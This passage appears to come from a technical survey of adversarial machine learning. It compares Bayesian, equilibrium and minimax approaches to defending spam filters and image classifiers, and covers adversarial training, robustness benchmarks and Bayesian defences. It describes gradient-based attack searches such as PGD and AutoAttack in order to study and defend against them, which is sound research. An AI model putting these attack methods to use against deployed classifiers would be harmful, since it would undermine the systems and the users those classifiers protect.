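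Kadane and Larkey answered in the same issue with a one-page *Reply to Professor Harsanyi*. Their position supports the rejoinder that a player may not have the information Harsanyi relies on. As *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* summarises their position, whether a player's opponent is rational, whether he thinks she is rational, and what he wants are all empirical questions. She should use all the evidence she has about his behaviour, but no rule of Bayesian rationality determines what she should conclude from it. Rational players can therefore reach an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. Kadane and Seidenfeld (2011) describe a similar argument by DeGroot and Kadane about games in which two Bayesians move in sequence. The players' best strategies need not form an equilibrium, and neither player has to know the other's best choice.

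Howard Raiffa, another early proponent of this approach, developed advice for only one side in a negotiation. His theory prescribes what that side should do but only describes how the other side is likely to behave, and ARA keeps this distinction.

The usefulness of Harsanyi's information depends on the game. If the toy defender knows that $c$ is above 5, she knows a rational spammer will send plain mail whatever he expects, so she can avoid the regress. ARA also uses this information. Banks and colleagues show that if every utility the defender considers possible for the attacker makes one attack worse than another against every defence, she must give the worse attack a probability of 0. In the inspection example, rationality rules out neither attack, because each is the best response to a belief the attacker might hold.

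### Aumann's defence of equilibrium

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) tried to show that the two views do not conflict. He accepted that players should assign probabilities to each other's acts, but argued that Kadane and Larkey had ignored the important constraint that a rational player must consider how the others reason about her.

His result concerns correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which the players' choices need not be independent. Suppose a device draws a pair of actions $(d,a)$ with probability $p(d,a)$ and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither gains by disobeying. For the defender, this means that

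$$\sum_a\big[\psi_D(d,a)-\psi_D(d',a)\big]\,p(d,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for all } d,d',$$

and the attacker has a matching condition.

Aumann illustrates this with the game of chicken. Two drivers each get 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The device never tells both to go and gives each of the other three outcomes a probability of one third. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go, so yielding is worth 4 on average and going is worth 3.5. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by going instead of 6. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average, more than the $4\tfrac23$ in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

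A correlated equilibrium can arise without a real device. Aumann assumes that the players start from a common prior over everything uncertain, including each other's actions, and then receive different information. If it is common knowledge that each player maximises expected utility given their own information, their joint actions follow a correlated equilibrium. This is because each action is the best one given the information that led to it, and averaging over all the information that leads to the same action gives the condition above.

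In a two-player game with exactly opposed interests, every correlated equilibrium combines minimax-optimal strategies. The inspection example has only one correlated equilibrium, in which all four combinations of choices are equally likely and the defender loses 0.5 on average. Aumann lets the probability of one half express the attacker's ignorance of which feature the defender will check. The defender may know her own choice, and neither player has to toss a coin.

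Aumann acknowledges that the common prior is the only part of his model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. Without it, little of his conclusion remains. In any two-player game where no action is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative, and sometimes worse), both players can then expect payoffs as close as they like to their maximum. In the inspection example, the defender could expect to catch almost every attack while the attacker expected almost all of them to succeed. At least one of them would be wrong, though neither need have made an error of reasoning. Aumann considers such results too weak to be useful and defends the common prior by arguing that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

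Kadane and Larkey deny that rationality determines what a player should expect of a rational opponent. Harsanyi and Aumann object that she should not form her expectations without working out how such an opponent would reason about her. Under ARA, she should analyse the opponent's reasoning, but ARA does not assume a common prior, so it avoids Aumann's criticism of Kadane and Larkey without leading to Aumann's conclusion.

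*Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* gives a different basis for the common prior. The players reveal their probabilities and utilities by accepting gambles, and the prior follows if nobody can make a certain profit from those gambles. This approach might suit traders in a market, but an attacker has no reason to offer the defender gambles that reveal his plans.

Larrouy and Lecouteux have a more practical objection to Aumann. In his model, the theorist constructs the players' beliefs from the choices they make, so they cannot help a player who has not yet chosen. Larrouy and Lecouteux propose that a player forms beliefs by imagining herself in the opponent's position, then revises them until they are consistent with the opponent being rational. They warn that people who do this tend to attribute too much of their own thinking to others. ARA carries the same risk when a defender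 bases her estimate of the attacker's beliefs on her own, as the company that feared a flood of web traffic did.

### Are the two notions of rationality compatible?

Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, questioned an assumption both camps share, that a player can treat the opponent's acts as ordinary uncertain events. Bayesian decision theory rests on axioms about a person's preferences, and Mariotti showed that two of the less controversial ones, ordering and dominance, are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. Roughly, ordering requires a person to be able to rank her options consistently, and dominance requires her to prefer an option that is better whatever happens. Mariotti traced the conflict to the way decision theory separates what a person chooses from the state of the world she faces.

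Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* discusses a related objection that Mariotti published in 1996. Decision theorists infer a person's probabilities by changing her options and observing what she chooses. This works for rain, because offering a bet does not change the weather. But if somebody offered the defender in the inspection example a large prize for checking feature 1, she would check it, and an attacker who knew about the prize would corrupt feature 2. The offer would therefore change the probability it was supposed to measure.

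Hammond adopts Battigalli's solution, which is to suppose that there is an exact copy of the defender who can bet on the game but cannot affect it. The copy's bets reveal her probabilities, and the defender must have the same ones because the two are identical. Hammond concludes that a player in a game should maximise subjective expected utility after all. This answers the 1996 objection but not Harsanyi's, because the bets show what the defender believes but not whether she has good reason to believe it. Hammond regards the infinite regress as an inevitable part of modern game theory.

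### Different answers from the same uncertainty

Rios and Rios Insua (2012) developed ARA for simultaneous attacks, along with two models in which the defender moves first. They formalised the nested analysis described above. Banks and colleagues report that ARA and Bayesian equilibrium may give different solutions in simultaneous games.

A small change to the inspection example shows how this happens. Suppose the attacker gains an extra amount $t$ from corrupting feature 1, whether or not she checks it. He knows $t$, but the defender thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.6. If $q$ is his probability that she will check feature 1, he corrupts feature 1 when

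$$(1-q)+t>q,\qquad\text{that is, when } t>2q-1.$$

In the Bayesian equilibrium, the defender must be willing to check either feature, so the attacker must corrupt each feature half the time. The middle value of $t$ is 0.2, so $2q-1=0.2$ and the defender checks feature 1 with probability $q=0.6$. She loses 0.5 on average.

An ARA defender can have the same beliefs about $t$ but no idea what the attacker expects her to do, and so consider every $q$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a given $t$, he corrupts feature 1 if $q$ is below $(1+t)/2$. The probability that he does so, averaged over $t$, is 0.6. She therefore checks feature 1 every time and expects to lose 0.4.

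The two solutions differ only because of what she assumes about $q$. Only the equilibrium requires his belief to match how she actually chooses. If the ARA forecast is right, her average loss is 0.4 when she always checks feature 1, compared with 0.48 under the equilibrium strategy. If he has worked out what she will do, he corrupts feature 2 and she loses 1 every time, while the equilibrium strategy would have kept her average loss at 0.5.

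## Preparing for the worst case

A defender who trusts neither her estimate of the attacker's payoffs nor her forecast of his behaviour can still limit her losses. She works out the most that each defence could cost her and picks the defence for which that figure is smallest. This is the minimax rule:

$$d_{minimax}=\arg\min_d\,\max_a\,L(d,a).$$

Here $L(d,a)$ is her expected loss if she chooses $d$ and he chooses $a$. To use the rule, she needs to know her own losses and which attacks are possible, but not what the attacker wants.

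### The same formula in statistics and in games

The rule is much older than machine learning security. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote on it from 1939 onwards. In Wald's model, a statistician must choose a procedure without knowing the true state of the world, and nature is an opponent who picks the state worst for the statistician.

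Suppose someone wants to estimate from 100 tosses how often a coin lands heads. The obvious estimate is the share of heads. Its mean squared error depends on the coin and is largest, at 0.0025, if the coin is fair. The minimax estimate adds five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails before taking the share, so 60 heads give an estimate of 0.591 instead of 0.6. Its mean squared error is about 0.0021 for every coin, which is lower than that of the obvious estimate if the coin lands heads between about 29% and 71% of the time, and higher outside that range.

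An attacker, unlike Nature, may choose his action to hurt the defender. If he gains exactly what she loses, his best response to $d$ is the attack that maximises $L(d,a)$. A Stackelberg leader who expects this response chooses $d$ to minimise $\max_a L(d,a)$, which is the minimax rule again. Here the defender uses the maximum because she predicts that the attacker will choose it, whereas in Wald's theory the decision-maker uses it as a precaution because she has no basis for a prediction.

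In the toy problem, the defender can lose up to 10 with the lenient filter, 7 with the medium one and 6 with the strict one, so she chooses the strict filter. Choosing at random would not help, because she loses at least 6 against disguised spam under every filter.

She can follow the rule without knowing the spammer's cost $c$, but knowing it would not help her. If $c$ were 100, no spammer would use disguise, yet under the rule she would still accept a loss of 6 when the lenient filter would reduce it to 2. If she believed the earlier forecast, in which $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 8, her average loss would be 2.2 higher with the strict filter than with the medium one.

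The answer also depends on which attacks she considers possible. Suppose the spammer had a third option that caused her a loss of 8 under the strict filter and 7 under the medium one. She would switch to the medium filter, even if the spammer would lose far more from the new attack than he could gain.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues used the same formula to train image classifiers:

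$$\min_w\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(w,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $w$ the network's weights and $\delta$ a change to the image. The images come from their ordinary distribution, but the attacker may make the worst change to each one that the set $S$ allows. In these experiments, $S$ contained every $\delta$ that altered each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, $\varepsilon$ was 8.

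Training alternates between an inner search and an outer update. The inner search looks for a damaging change by projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point within the limits and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(w,x^t,y)\Big).$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and the search moves the value by $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ brings back any value that goes past the limit, so a value that was 100 in the original image stays between 92 and 108. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2. The fast gradient sign method is the same search with a single step.

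The outer update then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, as in ordinary training. The search is repeated for the next batch of images, using the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies the update for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst change can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

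If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no allowed attack will fool the network. But the search may miss the worst change. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence about gradient-based attacks, but it cannot rule out a rare, much worse change that such searches miss.

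An ordinary network classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the adversarially trained one classified 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack, and to 64.2% under a seven-step attack prepared on a separately trained copy, without access to the network itself. Network size also mattered, because the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against strong attacks learned to give the same answer for every image.

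A weak inner search can make adversarial training useless against stronger attacks. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained only on single-step attacks. By the end of training, it correctly classified 94% of images altered by the single-step method, 75% of unaltered images, and none of the images altered by a stronger attack. It had learned to recognise the particular alterations that the single-step method produces.

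### What the allowed set leaves out

The defender has to specify $S$, but not the attacker's aims or costs. The method assumes that he can make any change in $S$ at no cost and no change outside it. In the toy problem, the defender would ask only whether the spammer can disguise his mail and, if so, set $c$ to zero.

Preparing for the worst case can waste information about the attacker. In Brückner and Scheffer's spam experiments, a filter that took the spammer's aims into account usually beat a worst-case version. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) object that adversarial training ignores uncertainty about the attacker's strategy. Their model includes adversarial training as a limiting case.

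The set may also be too small. Rios Insua and colleagues point to calls for attack models more realistic than a limit on distance. One example is the adversarial patch, which conspicuously changes part of an image instead of slightly changing all of it. Training a network against small changes does not guarantee that it will resist a patch. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that worst-case accuracy was below random guessing in a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths.

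The set of changes a defender prepares for may also be too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, had altered within the usual limit of 8. They estimate that people classify about 90% of attacked images correctly, because roughly one in ten no longer looks like its label. A network that classifies those images as people do is marked wrong. The human study was small, but the problem resembles that of the phishing emails that an unrestricted attacker turned into gibberish, because in both cases the defender trains against changes that defeat the purpose of the task.

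### The loss is a stand-in for the error

The attacker in this zero-sum game wants the classifier to make mistakes. Each classification is either right or wrong, so the error jumps between 0 and 1 and has no gradient that a search could use. Both sides therefore use a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

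Robey and colleagues object that substituting cross-entropy for the error suits only the defender. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so the defender makes errors rare by making it small. But an attacker can make it large without causing an error.

Suppose there are ten classes, and the attacker can choose between two changes. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class at most 0.10. The other gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51.

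| Change | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Is the answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads the probability | 0.11 | 2.21 | No |
| Favours one wrong class | 0.49 | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first change and fails, although the second would have succeeded.

Robey and colleagues instead let him maximise the amount by which some wrong class outscores the correct one:

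$$\max_{j\ne y}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ \big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$. If the result is positive, the change causes an error. If it isn't, no allowed change does. The expression is smooth for each wrong class, so he can run one gradient search per class and keep the best result. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the two sides now have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

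When used as an attack, the new search came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. It used 30 steps and no restarts, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts.

The results for training are more mixed. With the standard method, a small network's accuracy under a ten-step attack peaked at 46.7% and fell to 39.9% by the end of training, a pattern known as robust overfitting. With the new method, it peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%. But when each network was at its best, a stronger attack reduced the accuracy of both to about 44.3%. The network trained with the new method classified more unaltered images correctly, 85.4% against 83.7%. A defender who stops standard training at the right moment would therefore gain little robustness by switching to the new method.

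The objection is about how to compute the game. The attacker still wants only to cause errors, and he still faces no penalty for changes within $S$. The toy game is non-zero-sum for a different reason: disguise lowers the spammer's payoff without raising the defender's.

### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Alternating between attack and retraining resembles a game in which each side keeps best-responding to the other's last move. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this process may never converge for linear classifiers.

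The trouble comes from features that the attacker can shift far enough to reverse which class has the higher average. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.02. The classifier gives it a positive weight, so he shifts each class by 0.02 and the averages become −0.01 and 0.01. The retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. He then shifts the original averages the other way, to 0.03 and −0.03, and the weight turns positive again. With enough features like this and strong enough regularisation, the weights keep changing for ever.

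The game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives such features no weight. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts each class by only 0.01, so that the feature averages zero in both classes and the defender can learn nothing from it.

She can find this classifier by anticipating his response to each set of weights, as a Stackelberg leader would. He can lower the score in favour of the correct class by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, so she solves

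$$\min_w\ \mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 or −1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The attack no longer appears as a separate move.

Balcan and colleagues tested both procedures on artificial data with one feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with the averages given above. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. The anticipating defender's classifier was about 70% accurate on both.

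Their theorem assumes that each side responds fully before the other moves again. When they trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the two methods were about equally robust if the defender took one gradient step per round. The robustness of alternating training fell by about 10 percentage points with a second step and almost 20 with a third. This shows that training harder against the latest attack can make a classifier less robust, but not that neural network training will cycle, since it usually takes one step per attacked batch.

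### Robustness and clean accuracy in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under attack, using AutoAttack and any stronger result its maintainers know of. The table shows three of its entries for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
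| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these is the leader. A rival model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but another attack lowered this to 73.10%. Such a score is always an upper limit on true worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find more errors.

Progress at the top of the leaderboard has stalled. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 300 million synthetic images, and predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however large models and datasets become. Matching human performance by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. They expect better algorithms and architectures to help more than scale.

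Recent work has tried to reduce both the compute needed for training and the loss of accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) studies fast methods that can suddenly lose their robustness during training. It adds a safeguard to a method that had collapsed in half of its runs. None of four runs with the safeguard collapsed, and the small network reached 50.45% under AutoAttack. The one method that did better needed several times as much compute. *Generalist++* (2025) tries to improve clean accuracy and robustness together. On ImageNet, one version raised clean accuracy from 68.46% to 68.70% and robustness to two kinds of attack by 0.95 points.

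Bunzel measured how much clean accuracy robust models lose by comparing 186 of them with ordinary models. The table gives averages for three groups. The gap is the difference in clean accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one with the same or a similar architecture.

| Images and limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap in points | Share of attacks at which robustness pays |
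|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 35% |
| ImageNet, 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 15% |

About half of the architecture matches are approximate, and the ordinary models come from papers with different training methods. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and barely changes the other two gaps.

The last column follows from the others if the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally bad. If the gap is $g$ and the robust model's accuracy under attack is $r$, the robust model makes fewer errors overall once the share of attacked images exceeds $g/(g+r)$. For the leader on CIFAR-10, that share is only about 1.5% against the leaderboard's ordinary model and about 7% against the best ordinary classifier, which has 99.5% clean accuracy.

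So the case for adversarial training depends heavily on how often attacks happen, which the minimax formula leaves out. A defender who can estimate this frequency but doesn't fully trust the estimate needs a rule that relies on it only partly.

### The worst of several forecasts

She can start from a set $\mathcal F$ of forecasts that she considers reasonable and prepare for the worst of them:

$$\min_d\ \max_{F\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_a L(d,a)\,p_F(a\mid d).$$

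If the set contains a single forecast, the rule gives the ordinary ARA solution. It becomes the minimax rule when the set contains every possible forecast, because one of those forecasts gives the worst attack a probability of 1. Statisticians call the general rule minimax over a set of priors, or gamma-minimax.

Suppose the toy defender still thinks $c$ is spread evenly over a range of width 5, but isn't sure the range runs from 3 to 8. Disguise becomes more likely as the range moves lower, so the worst forecast is always the lowest one. The table shows her worst expected loss for each filter.

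| How far the range may shift either way | Lenient | Medium | Strict | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.2 | 3.8 | 6 | Medium |
| Up to 1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 6 | Medium |
| Up to 3 | 10 | 6.2 | 6 | Strict |

With a shift of up to 1, the lowest range is 2 to 7. The spammer then disguises his mail with probability 0.6 under the lenient filter and 0.4 under the medium one. With a shift of up to 3, the lowest range is 0 to 5, and the two probabilities rise to 1 and 0.8.

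The choice in the last row is hard to defend if she has much confidence in her original forecast. The strict filter reduces her loss by 0.2 if the range is as low as it could be, but increases it by 2.2 if her original forecast was right. Like the ordinary minimax rule, this rule depends only on the worst member of the set, so a forecast she included just to be safe can determine her choice.

### Between the average and the worst case

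Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to data. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data, and let $D(Q,P)$ be the smallest average cost of altering data from $P$ until they follow another distribution $Q$. The defender trains for the worst distribution within a budget $r$:

$$\min_w\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le r}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(w,x,y)\big].$$

Adversarial training limits how much the attacker can change each image. Here the attacker has a single budget for all the images, and can use most of it on the ones that are easiest to push across the decision boundary.

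In the toy problem, this freedom can change the defender's choice of filter, even between two sets that both seem to mean "off by 1". One set shifts the whole range of $c$ down by 1, so every possible cost falls by 1. The other lets costs move by 1 on average, in whatever way hurts the defender most. Under the medium filter, the worst case in this second set lowers costs between 4 and about 7.2 to just below 4 and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability of disguise is then 0.83, and her expected loss is 6.3 instead of 4.6. She now prefers the strict filter, as she would for any average movement above about 0.76.

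If the attacker pays a price $\gamma$ for each unit of alteration instead of having a fixed budget, the problem becomes

$$\min_w\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(w,x',y)-\gamma\,W(x,x')\big\}\Big],$$

where $W(x,x')$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, as in the game of Dalvi and colleagues. He now weighs damage against cost, like the spammer in the prediction games, except that the damage he wants is still exactly the defender's loss.

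A simpler compromise is to mix the average and the worst case directly. Suppose the defender thinks that her forecast is sound with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise tells her nothing. She then minimises

$$(1-\eta)\sum_a L(d,a)\,p_D(a\mid d)+\eta\,\max_a L(d,a).$$

In the toy problem, the medium filter has a value of $3.8+3.2\eta$ and remains the best choice until $\eta$ reaches about 0.69, so she has to distrust her forecast a great deal before the strict filter becomes worthwhile.

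Probabilistic robustness ignores a small share of the possible changes. A classifier $f$ meets the standard at $x$ if

$$\Pr_{\delta\sim R}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\ge 1-\tau,$$

where $R$ is a distribution over allowed changes, often uniform, and $\tau$ is the share of failures that the defender will tolerate. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for robustness of this kind. Applied to the toy defender's uncertainty about $c$, the idea is to ignore the worst share $\tau$ of the possible costs and prepare for the rest. She chooses the strict filter if $\tau$ is below 20%, the medium one between 20% and 40%, and the lenient one above that.

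This standard can be far easier to meet than worst-case robustness. Suppose a classifier gives equal weight to 2,000 weak features like those in the artificial data of Balcan and colleagues. In units of that weight, the average score in favour of the correct class is $2{,}000\times0.01=20$. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.02 toward the wrong class lowers the score by 40, so the classifier is almost always wrong. If each feature instead changes by a random amount of up to 0.02 in either direction, the changes nearly cancel and their total has a standard deviation of only about 0.5, so the classifier is almost always right.

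The classifier is therefore useless against the worst change but nearly perfect against a random change with the same limit on each feature. Probabilistic robustness is a sensible standard for camera noise, or for an attacker who cannot learn which direction to change the input. An attacker who can search will look for the rare changes that the defender may ignore under this standard.

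## Training and running classifiers under an uncertain attack

A defender who has forecast how an attacker would alter inputs can use the forecast during either classification or training. When an input arrives, she can work out what it may have looked like before any attack and classify those possible originals. Alternatively, she can train the classifier on simulated attacks drawn from the forecast and then run it as usual. Both methods average over the changes she considers plausible, whereas adversarial training uses only the worst change.

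### Inferring the original input

Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the version the defender receives, and $y$ the true class. Her forecast assigns a probability $p(x'\mid x)$ to each altered version of each original. Arce and colleagues call this a channel, by analogy with a noisy communication line, whose output can differ from its input.

The defender wants $p(y\mid x')$ but doesn't know $x$, so she sums over the possibilities:

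$$p(y\mid x')=\sum_x p(y\mid x,x')\,p(x\mid x').$$

If the attack depends only on the original input, then $x'$ reveals nothing more about the class once $x$ is known, and $p(y\mid x,x')=p(y\mid x)$. Applying Bayes' rule to $p(x\mid x')$ gives the prediction-time formula:

$$p(y\mid x')=\frac{\sum_x p(y\mid x)\,p(x'\mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_x p(x'\mid x)\,p(x)}.$$

An ordinary classifier trained on clean data supplies $p(y\mid x)$, and $p(x)$ is how common each input is when nobody interferes.

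The spam filter of Naveiro and colleagues uses a variant of this formula, because only spammers alter their mail. The channel then depends on the class as well, and

$$p(y\mid x')\;\propto\;p(y)\sum_x p(x'\mid x,y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

For legitimate mail the sum has a single term, the message itself, which leads to the blocking rule given earlier.

### Sampling possible originals

Naveiro and colleagues listed every possible original message. Gallego Alcalá (2021) points out in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* that the length of such a list grows in proportion to $n$, the number of words, if the spammer may change one word, and in proportion to $n^2$ if he may change two. If he may change them all, the list has $2^n$ entries.

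*Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024) uses approximate Bayesian computation to sample possible original inputs instead of listing them. This method needs only the ability to simulate an attack, not a formula for its probability. The defender draws an input $x$ from the clean distribution $p(x)$. She then draws a set of payoffs and beliefs for the attacker, as in adversarial risk analysis, and works out what he would turn $x$ into. She keeps $x$ if the result matches the input she received, $x'$, and otherwise discards it and starts again. The chance of drawing and keeping a particular $x$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(x'\mid x)$, so the kept originals follow $p(x\mid x')$. Finally, she averages the classifier's predictions over them.

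Exact matches can be rare. In the earlier example with "prize" and "meeting", about one simulated spam message in 194 ends up containing exactly those two words. Collecting 1,000 possible originals would take nearly 200,000 simulations, and about 97% of the 1,000 would have contained only "prize". With more features, the defender has to accept near misses within some tolerance. A wide tolerance saves time but also accepts originals that could not have produced what she received. Arce and colleagues point out that the method scales poorly to inputs with many features.

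### Averaging over attacks during training

An image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels. The defender therefore can't list all the original images that an attacker might have altered to produce it, and randomly simulated attacks will almost never match it. For problems of this size, Gallego Alcalá forecasts the attack during training instead of when the classifier runs.

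The defender simulates attacks in a way that accounts for two kinds of uncertainty. She doesn't know exactly how the attacker will alter an image, so she adds random noise to attacks that follow the gradient, and she can also vary the size and number of the steps. The attacker doesn't know her network exactly, so she simulates attacks on many plausible versions of its weights. She gets these versions by adding noise to the training steps too, which keeps the weights moving among plausible values instead of settling on one.

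In a spam test where only the weights varied, a logistic regression and a neural network trained this way reached accuracies of 0.946 and 0.960 under attack, higher than the 0.931 and 0.937 that the ordinary versions reached on clean mail. Gallego Alcalá attributes the improvement to regularisation, as Rios Insua and colleagues did for the earlier filter. On MNIST, the method was more robust than adversarial training, especially against stronger attacks.

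Arce and colleagues put training of this kind into a general formula. Their models are Bayesian: instead of choosing one set of weights $w$, the defender keeps a posterior distribution over all of them and averages the predictions. During training, she pretends that somebody altered each clean input $x_i$ before its label $y_i$ was generated. The probability of the label is then an average over simulated attacks,

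$$p(y_i\mid x_i,w)=\mathbb E_{x_i'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,w)}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\big],$$

and the posterior is

$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_i \mathbb E_{x_i'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,w)}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the training data. The channel now depends on $w$ because an attacker who knows something about the network will use it. To classify a new input, the defender needs no list of originals:

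$$p(y\mid x')=\int p(y\mid x',w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

### Fitting the posterior

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network. Arce and colleagues approximate it by a simpler distribution $q(w)$, such as a separate normal distribution for each weight, and choose the $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim q}\Big[\sum_i\log\mathbb E_{x_i'}\,p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p).$$

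The first term rewards weights that predict the labels well under attack. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ has moved from the prior $p(w)$. Since the logarithm of an average is awkward to optimise, they replace it with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger:

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim q}\Big[\sum_i\mathbb E_{x_i'}\log p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p).$$

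Each training step then only needs to sample weights from $q$, simulate an attack on each input in the batch, and compute the gradient of the loss on the altered inputs.

Replacing the logarithm of the average probability with the average of the logarithms makes the defender more cautious. Suppose two attacks are equally likely, and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The logarithm of the average is −0.69, but the average of the logarithms is −1.20 because the low probability under the second attack reduces it sharply.

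It also matters for what the model learns. Arce and colleagues use a simple linear model to prove that the prediction-time and training-time formulas generally give different predictions. A numerical example shows how large the difference can be. Let $y$ equal $3x$ plus noise, where both $x$ and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1. The channel adds a random error with variance 1 to $x$, and the model receives the result, $x'$. With unlimited clean training data, each method predicts $y$ as a multiple of $x'$.

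| Method | Prediction | Mean squared error under alteration | Mean squared error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the channel | $3x'$ | 10 | 1 |
| Infer the original | $1.5x'$ | 5.5 | 3.25 |
| Train with the logarithm of the average | $1.94x'$ | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Train with the average of the logarithms | $1.5x'$ | 5.5 | 3.25 |

The approximation does better here than the formula it approximates. When the defender averages the logarithms, she trains on altered inputs paired with their true labels, which is what she will face in use. The exact formula treats the label as a product of the altered input, but the attacker alters an input that already has a true class. The last column shows how much performance the defender loses by preparing for alterations that don't come.

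### Two familiar defences as limits

Adversarial training is the limiting case of the training-time method in which the defender has no uncertainty. The channel puts all its probability on the worst allowed change, and the single set of weights that maximises the posterior replaces the full posterior. With a flat prior, these weights minimise the total loss under the worst allowed changes.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a limiting case of the prediction-time method. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Arce and colleagues derive it by assuming that the channel adds normally distributed noise, that there is a single best set of weights, and that $p(x)$ is flat. If $x'$ is $x$ plus this noise and every $x$ was equally likely beforehand, the possible originals follow the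 same normal distribution centred on $x'$, because the normal distribution is symmetric. Averaging over them is therefore the same as averaging over noisy copies of $x'$.

The flat $p(x)$ in this derivation is an odd assumption. It treats a grid of random pixels as being as likely to be the original image as a picture of a 7, so the smoothed classifier uses no information about what real images look like.

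### When two conditionals do not fit together

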